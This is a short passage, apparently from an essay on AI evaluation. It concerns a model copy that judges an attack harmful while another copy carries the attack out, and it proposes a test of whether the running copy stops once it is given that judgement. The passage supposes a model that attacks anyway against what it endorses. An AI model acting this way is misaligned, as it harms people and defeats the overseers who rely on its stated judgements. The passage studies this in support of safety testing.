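One copy of a model may judge an action while another carries it out, a further difficulty that has no close human parallel. Daniel does his thinking during his week away and goes back to work himself on Monday. But when one copy of a model considers an attack and calls it harmful, its conversation ends and the judgement never reaches the copy carrying out the task. Stroganov's models are an exception, because they wrote their conclusions into the next version's instructions. A tester could similarly give the running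 copy the other copy's judgement and reasons, and ask for a reply before the task continues. If the running copy accepts the judgement and stops, the two copies differed more in information than in values. If it accepts the judgement and attacks anyway, it is acting against what it endorses within a single run, and ignorance of the judgement can't explain why.
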